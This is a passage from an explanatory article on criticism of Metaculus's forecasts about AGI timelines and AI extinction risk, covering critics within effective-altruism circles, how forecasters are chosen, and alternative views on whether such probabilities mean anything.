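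That inference would be reasonable if the record were strong, but the resolved AI questions include some large misses in both directions. Even a strong record on the pace of progress wouldn't answer the objection about extinction, since people can predict benchmark scores well without knowing how dangerous the resulting systems will be. Hickman accepted that differences in worldview explain much of the disagreement about AI risk, but didn't discuss whether people with one worldview are more likely to become forecasters.

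### Critics from inside

Much of the criticism of Metaculus's AI forecasts comes from people in or close to the communities that supposedly dominate it. Todd co-founded an organisation that grew out of effective altruism, Lifland's team had links to the movement, and Raveh, Mukobi and Grilo held their discussion on its forum. The circle is small, and some critics and defenders have worked together. Hickman, for example, was one of the 11 people behind the Samotsvety forecasts that Lifland published.

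This weakens the idea that the communities simply treat Metaculus forecasts as their own view. In the same EA Forum discussion, a user called titotal predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years and that AI was heading for a bubble like the dot-com boom. People with similar interests evidently disagree about both the date and the value of the forecast.

Insiders can also spot some faults that outsiders could easily miss. Lifland, for example, knew from experience how the points system rewarded quick forecasts. But insiders tend to assume that a better-chosen group would produce a useful number. Lifland's remedy was to prefer people who had spent more time on AI risk, and his list of them began with Cotra and Carlsmith. Consulting the people who have read the most would not help if the main problem is that everyone in the field has read the same arguments.

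Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, at least for extinction, because they think nobody has the evidence to justify a number, however carefully someone chooses the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend that officials use AGI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for and avoid planning around a single date. They also want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join the work, because forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines.

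Metaculus staff defended the accuracy of the site's AI forecasts in 2023, and Hickman defended the use of probabilities a year later. Neither reply addressed Todd's suspicion that an unusual group of people chooses to answer the AGI question.
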